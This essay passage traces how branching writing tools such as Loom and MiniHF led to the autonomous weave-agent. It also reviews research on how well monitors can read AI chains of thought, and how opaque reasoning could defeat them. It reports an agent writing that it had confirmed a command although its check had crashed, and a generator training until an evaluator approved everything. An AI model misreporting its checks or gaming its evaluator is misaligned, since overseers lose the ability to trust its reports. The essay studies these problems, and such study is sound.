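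Experiments suggest that reading the reasoning is useful in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors did far better with the chain of thought than with only actions and final outputs. OpenAI also gave 13 reasoning models instructions about what their chains of thought should look like. None of the current leading models complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time, so disguising their reasoning from a monitor may also be hard for them.

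Readable reasoning can be invalid even when the answer is correct. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. All the worked solutions in the training data were valid. On problems harder than those in training, up to 31.6 per cent of the models' correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

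In another version, the researchers shuffled some of the words in the training solutions. The model trained on them answered almost as accurately as before, even on harder problems, although none of its written solutions passed the check. So text can help a model reach an answer without being a valid argument for it. These models had only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues point out that invalid working doesn't rule out useful computation inside the model. The result is a reason not to read too much into a tidy explanation, particularly on unfamiliar problems.

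A monitor can also fail when it has all the information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of the code, and a reference answer. The jury had to rate each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On the main model's analyses, the jury agreed with human reviewers 42 per cent of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. Across analyses written by three models, the jury recognised only four of the 34 incorrect ones. One analysis it accepted described a memory error that could not occur, because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character.

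In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the written reasoning was accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers need evidence that written reasoning reflects the model's computation, and separate evidence that a monitor can use that reasoning.

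Developers' choices affect how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made reasoning easier to monitor with some training data but not with others, and that models that performed better weren't necessarily more transparent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that largely restores monitorability after other training has damaged it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises companies, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to look nice. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning, so outside readers can't inspect the original text.

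Models are also getting better at working without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. The length of the questions models can answer this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

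A new design could speed this up. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, September 2026) describes a report that OpenAI built its Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report is true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure that companies could use to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. An external search program would still record every branch such a model produced, but more of the reasoning behind each branch would be unreadable.

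## A documented path from branching interface to autonomous agent

John David Pressman, who publishes code as JD-P, went from developing a branching tool to developing an autonomous agent and explained his reasons along the way. He worked first on MiniHF, an open-source tool for writing with language models, and then on weave-agent, which writes and runs its own programs. Both use a tree search called Weave.

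### MiniHF and Weave

As in Loom, a MiniHF user could branch a text and choose which continuations to keep. MiniHF also saved these choices as training data for the model. The user was meant to imagine the kind of document in which a prompt would make sense, produce some examples, and train the model on them, rather than search for prompts the model already handled well.

Weave could take over the choosing. It works in rounds:

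1. The generator writes several continuations of the current text.
2. An evaluator scores each new branch.
3. The program extends promising branches until it has used up the budget for the round or reached a maximum depth.
4. It keeps the best branch, or the best few, and starts the next round from there.
5. When the total budget runs out, it returns the best text it has found.

The evaluator is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it shows good reasoning. The program doesn't need a written answer. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token:

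score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Anyone who can put a standard into words can therefore use it in a search without first collecting thousands of comparisons to train a reward model.

MiniHF's developers thought that tools like Loom naturally turn into tree searches, and that tree searches tend to turn into training pipelines. They reasoned that choosing continuations by hand is laborious, so a user who has rejected thousands of bad ones will want a program to do it instead. Once a program can pick out good text, that text can serve as training data.

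MiniHF covered only part of this path. Starlog's *MiniHF*, an apparently machine-written summary of the project's documentation, describes two small sets of weights added to one base model, one for the generator and one for the evaluator. Users could train the generator on their own data, but not yet the evaluator. The summary also claims that Weave builds in the user's earlier preferences, which is hard to reconcile with this limitation. If the summary is right about the limitation, a user's choices changed what the model wrote but not the standard by which Weave selected. The automatic selector at that stage was a general-purpose model that judged text by answering a question, and it had not learned to choose as the user did.

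The training pipeline had a worse problem. In one mode, the user supplied a list of principles, and training rewarded the generator for text that the evaluator judged to follow them. Starlog reports that a model trained this way for too long ended up saying "yes" to everything, an extreme case of over-optimisation. A likely cause is that the models tend to continue repetitions, so a passage full of the word "yes" makes "yes" the probable answer to any question. Keeping the evaluator's weights fixed during training didn't prevent this, because training could still push the generator towards text that exploited the flaw.

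The developers also say they designed Weave before reading *Tree of Thoughts*, which supports their account of how they came to the idea. But it also means that *Tree of Thoughts* describes a similar method developed separately from their Loom-like tool, so automated tree search did not depend on Loom.

### From supervised writing to delegated tasks

In *Weave Agent Specification*, a design document from May 2024, JD-P proposed using the same kind of search to carry out tasks. Chatbot users wait for every reply, which limits how much computation the developer can use to produce it. With an agent, JD-P wrote, "tasks are delegated instead of supervised", so the program can take longer over each decision, which makes search more practical.

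The planned agent would keep a list of steps, each with an action, the result it expects and questions for checking that result. JD-P's example is a dataset that teaches language models to draw pictures with text characters. The final checks include whether the data file exists, whether it contains such pictures, whether their source complies with copyright and whether the plan stays within $1,000.

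The list of steps starts empty. The model judges whether the steps so far would satisfy the final checks, works out what is missing, and adds or changes a step, such as creating a project folder. This repeats until the model predicts that the plan will succeed. The agent then carries out the steps and applies the same questions to the real results. If a result differs from the prediction, the agent returns to planning. Monte Carlo tree search, guided by yes-or-no questions, would make the local choices.

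The source of training data changes too. MiniHF learned from text a person had chosen, while the agent was meant to set up its own training when it met a task it couldn't do, and to add what it learned to a long-term collection. JD-P also planned a process like dreaming, in which the agent would generate text to connect its new experiences with its established values.

JD-P addressed safety in the specification, arguing that people can deploy agents only as far as the agents are reliable, and that a program with a definite task can stop when it strays too far from the plan, whereas a chatbot has to accept almost any request. JD-P also proposed search as a possible defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted through the training data. Several classifiers would check the text during generation, and the program would randomly switch whether "yes" or "no" meant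 approval, making it harder to train a model to fool the classifiers.

This design depends on the evaluator. JD-P wanted a model with a good grasp of human values to answer the questions, a question-writer that didn't invite cheating, and a generator that was unlikely to suggest unethical actions. The document names Goodhart's law as a threat to the design, since a measure tends to stop being a good one when people or programs aim at it. It suggests possible remedies, such as training in small rounds, but reports no experiments.

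### How weave-agent works

JD-P (2024) published the agent's code that December with the log of a run. Weave-agent works inside what looks like one long Python file. The language model reads recent parts of the file and adds a new block, which the framework may then run as a program. A cycle of blocks is called a tick:

- In the orientation block, the model discusses the situation as a conversation between several personas and decides what to do.
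- In the action block, it writes a program, and the framework runs it. The model gets up to three attempts.
- In the expectation block, it describes what success and failure would look like.
- In the observation block, it decides what to monitor.
- In the evaluation block, it writes a check of the result. This can be an ordinary test or a yes-or-no question for the evaluator.

The framework records the outcome and starts another tick. By default, a run can last six hours. A person writes the goal and a short demonstration, which ends with the message "Starting on the next tick you have full control."

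Weave searches over the text of each block. The code gives orientation blocks a larger budget than the others, and the names of the settings suggest what they mean:

| Setting | Most blocks | Orientation | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 256 | 256 | Maximum length of one continuation |
| Budget | 72 | 288 | Continuations in the whole search |
| Round budget | 24 | 96 | Continuations in one round |
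| Expand | 16 | 32 | Continuations generated at a time |
| Beam width | 1 | 1 | Branches kept after each round |
| Lookahead | 3 | 3 | How many continuations ahead a round can search |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.2 | Randomness in the search; low values follow the scores more closely |

On this reading, an ordinary block gets three rounds of 24 continuations. Choosing one branch of 24 supplies at most 4.6 bits of information, so three rounds supply at most about 14. A full tick allows 576 continuations (288 in the orientation block and 72 in each of the four others), or about 147,000 tokens. Janus, by comparison, typically reads fewer than five candidates before accepting one.

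The search can discard a bad continuation before the framework runs the block, but it can't undo the block's actions afterward. Weave-agent is therefore a search inside a controller, like a chess program.

Earlier versions used a shared task board that let the agent change its current task. The agent often failed to update the board, got stuck on the same task, or declared tasks finished too early. JD-P replaced the board with subagents that work like functions in a program. Each gets a task, a time limit and a required format for its answer. According to the code comments, this became possible after giving up on changing goals in the middle of a task. JD-P thus made the agent more coherent partly by removing the freedom to change aims that a Loom user has.

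### A win at tic-tac-toe

In the published run, the agent played tic-tac-toe, a game small enough for an ordinary program to play perfectly, against a basic computer opponent. An X was already in the centre square from the demonstration. The agent made three more moves and won after about 22 minutes. The settings allowed up to 2,592 continuations for those three moves.

Eight of the agent's 11 action programs crashed, six because they used the same undefined name. The agent's second move blocked a line that the opponent could have completed next, but only by chance, because its program chose at random between the two free corners. The agent then had two ways to win, in the right-hand column and on a diagonal, but its orientation block mentioned neither. The block also gave the wrong square as the opponent's latest move and left out that the opponent was one move from winning too. Even so,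 the log records an 85 per cent "yes" to the question of whether the block showed high-quality reasoning and proposed a reasonable solution.

The next program crashed. The one after that was meant to analyse a secret code, which was unrelated to the game, and it also crashed. The third took a random free corner. Only one corner was free, and it completed the diagonal.

The agent's own check then reported failure because it could not read the board. A check in the start-up file looked up the result in the server's game history and correctly recorded a win.

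The log also gives a rough idea of how well the evaluator could judge programs. It records an answer and a percentage for each program, and the answer is sometimes the less likely of the two, as in "Yes. (23.411%)". If each percentage is the probability of the printed answer, the average probability of "yes" was 51 per cent for the eight programs that crashed and 37 per cent for the three that ran. If each percentage is instead the probability of "yes", the averages change but the crashed programs still score higher. Eleven programs, several of them nearly identical, are too few to show that the evaluator tended to rate faulty code higher, but they give no sign that it could detect the fault that mattered most, a single wrong word. The evaluator was asked whether the program was a suitable step and used its tools properly, so a program could look suitable and still fail on its last line.

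### A wall in Nethack

*Weave-Agent gets stuck on a wall playing Nethack* (2025), a log from the following month, shows the same weakness in Nethack, a harder game that draws its dungeon in text characters. After more than an hour and a half, the agent's character was still on the first level, standing in a doorway with a wall directly below it. The agent kept pressing "j", the key for moving down, although a corridor began one step to the right.

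The agent concluded that something was wrong with the key. It pressed the key and waited 15 seconds, looked for error messages, and then pressed the key three times in a row. It also wrote that it had confirmed the game was receiving the command, although the program meant to check this had crashed. Its list of possible explanations included processing delays and a faulty method for sending keys, but not the wall. The evaluator gave this reasoning a 91 per cent "yes".

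More search would not necessarily have helped. The text met the question's criteria, such as having a discussion, several hypotheses and a plan, so a larger budget could have produced a more thorough investigation of the keyboard. A person choosing between the same continuations could have looked at the map and rejected them all.

These logs cover two runs on two games, and neither includes a comparison between Weave and another method. There seems to be no published benchmark result for weave-agent. A useful test would run the same agent on the same tasks with single samples, with best-of-n on an equal budget, and with Weave. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the search helped or whether the language model caused most of the failures. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the logs are also a poor guide to what a similar design could do with a current model.

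### What weave-agent took from Loom

In the code comments, JD-P acknowledges a limited debt to Janus, writing that the long Python file provides what Janus would call a "diegetic interface". In film, diegetic sound belongs to the world of the story, such as a radio playing in a character's kitchen. The Python file similarly gives the model a setting in which new events, errors and instructions can appear naturally. It also helps keep the model's point of view separate from whatever it is looking at, so that it doesn't just continue the text of a web page or a game. Users of base models frame their prompts in much the same way.

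According to the comments, the agent's ability to act draws on other work. The basic loop resembles ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions. Voyager and Cradle, two earlier agents, inspired the use of general programs as actions. So the Loom tradition contributed the framing and, through MiniHF, the search over text, while research on agents contributed the ability to act. The program could still pursue a goal without Weave by running single samples, though perhaps less well, but it would only be a writing tool if it couldn't run code.

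MiniHF, a small open-source project, shows that this path exists, and JD-P's notes make it unusually easy to follow. The notes don't show how common the path is, because developers whose branching tools never became agents have no such story to publish. They also don't show that the companies building the most capable agents learned anything from MiniHF.

Tapestry Loom, a more recent branching interface, may take the first of these steps. Its plans include a feature called "autoloom", which, as the name suggests, would automate some of the exploration of a tree. That would bring it roughly to where MiniHF was with Weave. Turning it into something like weave-agent would also require letting the program run what it chose.

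## The argument that steering tools lead to autonomous systems

When Reynolds and McDonell described their branching interface in 2021, they imagined two futures: one in which machines outgrow people and leave them behind, and one in which people rise along with the machines. They were building for the second, and wanted writers to feel "freed rather than replaced". The argument that tools like theirs help to bring about the first has six premises:

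1. A person choosing branches and a program choosing branches follow the same procedure.
2. Users have reason to replace the person with a program.
3. The choices people make in these tools can train the replacement.
4. What people learn from these tools reaches the builders of automated systems.
5. Without the tools, those builders would have lacked this knowledge or gained it later.
6. The resulting systems are more autonomous.

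A single developer can go from building steering tools to building an autonomous system, as JD-P did with MiniHF and then weave-agent. The premises about other builders support the larger claim that tools for steering by hand speed up the development of autonomous AI in general. The most capable systems come from a few large companies, so this claim depends on what those companies learned from people like Janus, and on how soon they would have learned it without them.

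### A shared procedure

A Loom user and a tree search program both generate continuations, compare them, extend one and sometimes go back. Developers can hand these operations to a program one at a time. In Reynolds and McDonell's adaptive branching, for example, a program already decided where to fork while a person chose the branch. Yao and colleagues list similar flexibility as an advantage of Tree of Thoughts, since a developer can change the language model, step size, evaluator or search order independently.

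However, the resemblance may be weak evidence of descent, because any process with several options at each step forms a tree, including a game of chess or a walk through a city. A chess program could also be called a "multiverse generator", but that would not show that chess programs descend from writing tools.

How general the procedure is doesn't affect whether a program can take the person's place, since a developer only has to replace the person's choice with a score. But it matters a great deal for the question of Loom's influence, because the more general a procedure is, the less anyone needs Loom to discover it.

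The premise also covers only choosing. For a person's editing and changes of aim, a developer has to build a substitute or do without.

### The person as the slow step

The most obvious reason to replace the person is speed. Amdahl's law gives the gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the job becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

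However large s is, the factor stays below 1/(1 − p). One commenter on *Cyborgism* worked out that delegating 90 per cent of one's research to a model can make it at most ten times as fast. Another thought this limit explained why agents are more effective than models that a person steers. A reader replied that 100 people can help to make a cake very quickly, but it still needs about half an hour in the oven. In a branching tool, the person's work is the step that extra help can't shorten.

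The objection gets stronger as models improve. Suppose that in each round the model takes 75 seconds to write five passages, and the person takes 75 seconds to read them and choose, which an automatic evaluator would do in one second.

| Generator | Round with a person | Round with an evaluator | Gain from replacing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 150 seconds | 76 seconds | 2.0 times |
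| Ten times as fast | 82.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 9.7 times |

Replacing the person doubles the speed of the process with the slow generator. With the fast one, the person accounts for 91 per cent of the time, and replacing them makes the process almost ten times as fast. A company that speeds up its generator therefore has more incentive to replace the person.

The reader with the cake example agreed that fully automatic systems would eventually win, but argued that nobody knew how far human-steered ones could go first, so people should build the tools and knowledge to stay involved for as long as possible. Better tools can also shorten the slow step, the person's reading. Kees and Janus suggested that a cheaper model could explore ahead and give the user an idea of what lies there. If such help cut the reading time in the example to 25 seconds, replacing the person would speed up the fast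 generator's rounds by a factor of 3.8 instead of 9.7, which would weaken the incentive to automate but not remove it.

Speed also matters little to someone who values choosing among the outputs. Janus wrote in *Cyborgism* that the main use of GPT-3 was to explore the boundaries of Janus's own thinking, rather than to automate routine tasks or write the same things faster. Much of the benefit was learning how the model behaves by spending hours a day with it. If a program read the candidates instead, it would produce more text, but Janus would learn less.

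In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, from the same month as their interface paper, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) discussed users who got GPT-3 to solve mathematics problems by guiding it through the steps in a dialogue. They noted that the need for a human guide limited the method's use in benchmarks and large-scale applications, and they looked for prompts that would make the guide unnecessary.

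One of their techniques replaced the human decision about when the model has finished reasoning and should give its answer. In their examples, a program calculated after each token how likely the model was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, the program inserted the phrase and the model completed the sentence.

The designers of a branching tool wanted writers to stay in charge of their stories, but wanted to remove the person from question answering. The premise is strong for tasks with a definite product and a good enough evaluator, but weak for open-ended exploration, which is what Loom's most committed user wanted the tool for.

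### Learning from recorded choices

Kees and Janus warned about this step in *Cyborgism*, writing that automating the direction a person supplies will "always be really tempting". They thought the temptation was hard to avoid because usefulness and agency tend to go together. A more accurate Wikipedia would be more useful without doing more on its own, but ChatGPT is more useful than Wikipedia in some ways partly because it does more on its own, such as putting together a summary. Kees and Janus feared that nearly every way of making a system more useful would also have it do more on its own. They expected work on tools for alignment researchers to "slide into pretty standard capabilities research", which makes AI systems more powerful, unless developers were very careful.

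In the essay, Janus considered several directions very valuable, including custom models trained on a user's own interactions, tools that would make such data easier to collect, and training on feedback that people give during their daily work. Janus wanted these models to support the person, but a developer could be tempted to use the same records to train a replacement.

Janus's longest branch has about 300 pages. If Janus forked three times a page, it records about 900 choices that a program could learn from. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models needed around 2,000 comparisons before they did clearly better than chance. A choice among five candidates yields four comparisons, the winner against each loser, so the branch might supply 3,600. But the four comparisons share a winner, so they carry less information than four separate judgements would.

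The records are also ambiguous. Janus stops at the first candidate that is good enough, so the others may be worse or unread. A user may also plan to return to a branch that nobody has continued. Kees and Janus mentioned eye-tracking as a speculative way to pass more information between the person and the model. It would also show which candidates the person had read, but not what they were trying to achieve.

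Companies can avoid these problems by paying raters to compare answers, which gives them cleaner data and much more of it. This supports the general claim that human choices can train an automatic selector, but it weakens the connection with steering tools, because the companies don't need records from Loom. There also seems to be no documented case of a company training an evaluator on Loom users' choices. Even MiniHF, which saved its users' choices, used them to train the generator and used a general-purpose model as the selector.

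Preference data is therefore a plausible route from steering tools to automation, but there is little sign that anyone has used it on a large scale. That could change if branching tools became popular, or if a developer wanted an evaluator that matched one person's taste, which paid raters can't supply.

### Who had tree search first

If Loom gave the builders of automated systems the idea of searching through a tree, the dates should at least allow it.

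| Date | Development | What chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Newell, Shaw and Simon begin to describe problem solving as tree search | A program |
| 2006 | Coulom names Monte Carlo tree search | A program that samples games |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Tree search with neural networks |
| Summer 2020 | Janus starts to retry and branch GPT-3's text, which leads to Loom | A person |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues select among summaries | A reward model |
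| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell describe their branching interface | A person |
| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues select among solutions to mathematics problems | A trained verifier |
| May 2023 | Yao and colleagues publish Tree of Thoughts | A prompted language model |
| 2024 onwards | Companies release reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | The model, within its chain of thought |

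Automatic tree search is more than 60 years older than Loom, while best-of-n sampling with a learned reward is about the same age. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries and used it to pick the best of several. Their paper came out when Janus had been using GPT-3 for only a few months. In 2020, OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 also had a "best of" setting, which generated several continuations and returned the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

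Karl Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published their work on verifiers after Reynolds and McDonell's paper, but it is much closer to the earlier work on reward models. Their verifier chose among finished solutions and did not branch partway through. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) lists a fine-tuned GPT-3 as solving 33 per cent of GSM8K problems on its own and 55 per cent with a verifier.

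Tree of Thoughts is the paper most likely to show the influence of the branching interface, since it resembles it most and came 27 months after the paper on it. Its 44 references include neither Loom nor anything by Reynolds and McDonell. They do include Newell and Simon on human problem solving, the 1968 paper on A* (twice), the chess computer Deep Blue, a survey of Monte Carlo tree search, a successor of AlphaGo, and the research on chain-of-thought prompting. Yao and colleagues describe their method as a modern version of classical search.

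The team's background fits this account, because they came to tree search from research on agents. Four of the seven authors worked at Google DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, and six had helped write the 2022 paper on ReAct, the agent method that weave-agent's basic loop resembles.

A missing citation is still weak evidence, because people often forget or never mention where they first saw an idea. Reynolds and McDonell wrote in their paper on prompting that they could not compile all the relevant contributions, because users had mostly shared successful techniques on blogs and social media. The idea of branching was public too. In *Cyborgism*, published three months before Tree of Thoughts, Kees and Janus listed "We can 'branch' its chains of thought" among GPT's advantages over people.

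Some invented numbers show how little the missing citation should change one's mind. Suppose that, before seeing the reference list, one thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Loom or its users influenced the team. Suppose also that an influenced team would cite them 30 per cent of the time, and an uninfluenced team 2 per cent of the time. Without a citation, the chance of influence falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 15 per cent.

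A citation would have raised it to 79 per cent. A single reference list also can't settle what other teams had read.

Stronger evidence is that several groups had the idea of tree search over text at about the same time. Yao and colleagues describe two concurrent methods, one called RAP, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to guide a language model's reasoning, and another in which a model scores its own steps during a tree search. MiniHF's developers also arrived at Weave independently, starting from a Loom-like tool. But if the others could develop tree search over text from game playing and classical planning, the field would have had it at about the same time without Loom.

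### Step-by-step prompting

The best argument that hobbyists influenced large companies concerns prompting. A language model often does better on a hard question if it writes out its reasoning before answering. In their paper on prompting, Reynolds and McDonell compared the written steps to scratch paper, which a model lacks if it has to answer with its first token. If the model answers first, the reasoning that follows tends to justify that answer instead of improving it.

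Janus reports in *Cyborgism* having written in 2020 about this method and why it works, about two years before it became widely known, and says other heavy users of GPT-3 knew about it too. Janus was recalling this in 2023, but the account fits what other people were posting in 2020. Reynolds and McDonell credit a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who used dialogues in AI Dungeon to lead GPT-3 through mathematics problems step by step and to make it check possible answers one by one. They also credit Zachary Robertson, who described a similar dialogue in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020).

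In the discussion below Robertson's post, one participant remarked that criticising a text seemed much easier than generating one, and was cautiously optimistic about prompting copies of GPT to check output. A few months later, Reynolds and McDonell similarly observed that GPT-3 was much more reliable at noticing errors in a passage than at writing one without errors. They suggested using language models to evaluate answers to open-ended questions. By February 2021 they had published a branching interface, a way to divide reasoning into steps and the idea of using a language model as a judge. These are the main parts of Tree of Thoughts, but Reynolds and McDonell did not combine them into an automatic search.

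Their evidence for step-by-step prompting was thin. They proposed adding the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and showed what GPT-3 wrote next. In one example, f(x) is x times x and the question asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81. The only systematic measurements in the paper concern translation from French. On the larger of two models, a bare prompt that named the two languages scored 33.3 without any examples, compared with 27.9 for a standard prompt with ten. That supported their view that a good prompt mostly points the model to something it can already do, but the translation tests didn't measure reasoning.

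In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested the idea properly. They added different sentences before the answer and measured how many problems a version of InstructGPT solved in MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

| Sentence added before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
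| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

Reynolds and McDonell's sentence produced 89 per cent of the improvement that the best sentence did. Kojima and colleagues credit them with the prompt, but add that they treated it as specific to one task and did not measure its effect. The criticism about measurement is right, but the one about specificity is a little unfair, because Reynolds and McDonell called the prompt generic and also tried it on a verbal analogy. The two teams also ended the reasoning in a similar way. Reynolds and McDonell inserted "Thus, the correct answer is", and Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

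Citations show that this knowledge did reach professional researchers. The Google team that introduced the term "chain-of-thought prompting" earlier in 2022 also cited Reynolds and McDonell's prompting paper, though not their paper on branching. Tree of Thoughts, by Yao and colleagues, cites the Google team's paper in turn, so two citations connect it to Reynolds and McDonell's work on prompting.

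Having a language model write out its reasoning is a technique that people discovered by guiding GPT-3 by hand, and it is now central to how automated systems reason. The written reasoning gives an automatic selector material to choose from. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, Kojima and colleagues solved 43.0 per cent of GSM8K by adding "Let's think step by step." When they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, the rate rose to 70.1 per cent. Tree of Thoughts branches between the reasoning steps, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to search within a long chain of thought.

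The builders of those systems would almost certainly have found step-by-step prompting anyway. KaryoKleptid, Robertson and Janus were all using it within months of GPT-3's release, and if any one of them had not been involved, the others would still have spread the idea. Kojima and colleagues also found that the method did little for smaller models, so it could hardly have become useful much before GPT-3, and anyone who experimented with a very large model had a good chance of noticing it.

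Researchers were also approaching step-by-step prompting from another direction. Kojima and colleagues list work from 2019 onwards that trained models to write out their reasoning, including that of Cobbe and colleagues, and a 2020 study that had GPT-2 and similar models break up questions without extra training. A team that has trained models to show their working could easily go on to ask a model without that training to do the same.

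The delay that Janus describes is also evidence against a strong influence. If large companies had been learning quickly from AI Dungeon players, step-by-step prompting would have been common by 2021. Instead, 15 months passed between Reynolds and McDonell's paper and the measurements by Kojima and colleagues. The hobbyists may have brought the method forward by some months, but probably not by years.

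The discovery also did not depend on a branching tool, since KaryoKleptid worked in AI Dungeon, which keeps a single history. The hobbyists had all paid long, close attention to one model's behaviour. Loom encourages such attention, which Janus considered its main benefit. The case is therefore better evidence for a claim about people who steer models by hand, whatever software they use, than for a claim about Loom.

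### Interface design

Interface design has had less opportunity to spread into automated systems, because most of it solves problems that only people have. Because a large tree can easily overwhelm a person, Reynolds and McDonell gave their users a map of the whole tree, a separate view for reading one branch from start to finish, chapters, bookmarks, tags and a search function. A search program needs only a record of each node's text, parent and score, and game programs have kept such records for decades.

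The more advanced versions of Loom were also hard to get. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, a reader who found the program frustrating learned that the public version was old and difficult to use, and that the newer ones were proprietary or otherwise unavailable. Few people building automated systems could therefore have studied a current version, although they could have read about Loom.

Weave-agent is a partial exception, since JD-P borrowed Janus's idea of presenting events to the model as part of a continuous document. But that idea concerns what the model reads and did not involve the screen layout.

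Interface design could also work against the argument's conclusion. A person who has to check an automatic search faces the same problem as a writer with 10,000 pages of branches. A map of the tree, a way to read any path from the root and a search function would help the checker find where the program made a bad choice. Knowledge gained from steering tools would then give people more control over automated systems.

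### Whether the result is more autonomous

Yao and colleagues accept the last premise for their own method. In their statement on its wider effects, they write that Tree of Thoughts lets language models make decisions "more autonomously and intelligently", and that future uses involving outside environments or people could be dangerous. They also see a benefit for safety, because steps written in readable language make the model's decisions easier to interpret and give people more opportunity to align them.

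Replacing a human selector doesn't always add autonomy, as the random picker in the council leaflet example showed. Autonomy increases more when a developer lets the program act on its selections, continue without review or set its own standard.

The ability to act also has a different history from tree search. The ReAct paper came out before Tree of Thoughts, and an agent can work without searching a tree. Search would probably make an agent more reliable, and people let reliable agents run for longer, so search contributes to autonomy indirectly.

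Even if all six premises were true, they would describe only one effect of steering tools. The tools also train people to notice when a model behaves strangely, and they give some users a reason to stay in charge. Whether the tools make autonomous AI more likely on balance depends on how these effects compare with a possible gain of a few months in prompting, and nobody has measured either.

Kees and Janus worried most that a tool that helps alignment researchers think would also help the people who build autonomous agents. This path is shorter because it requires no transfer of methods. In *Cyborgism* they hoped to find tools that would help alignment researchers more, because alignment research is more verbal and philosophical, while capabilities research relies more on experiments and trial and error. But they expected most tools to help both groups. They considered avoiding public demonstrations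 and tools that work out of the box, and keeping parts of the work secret if that wasn't enough. They recognized that these barriers would weaken as the tools improved, and wrote that they had to be willing to shut the project down if the risks grew too great.
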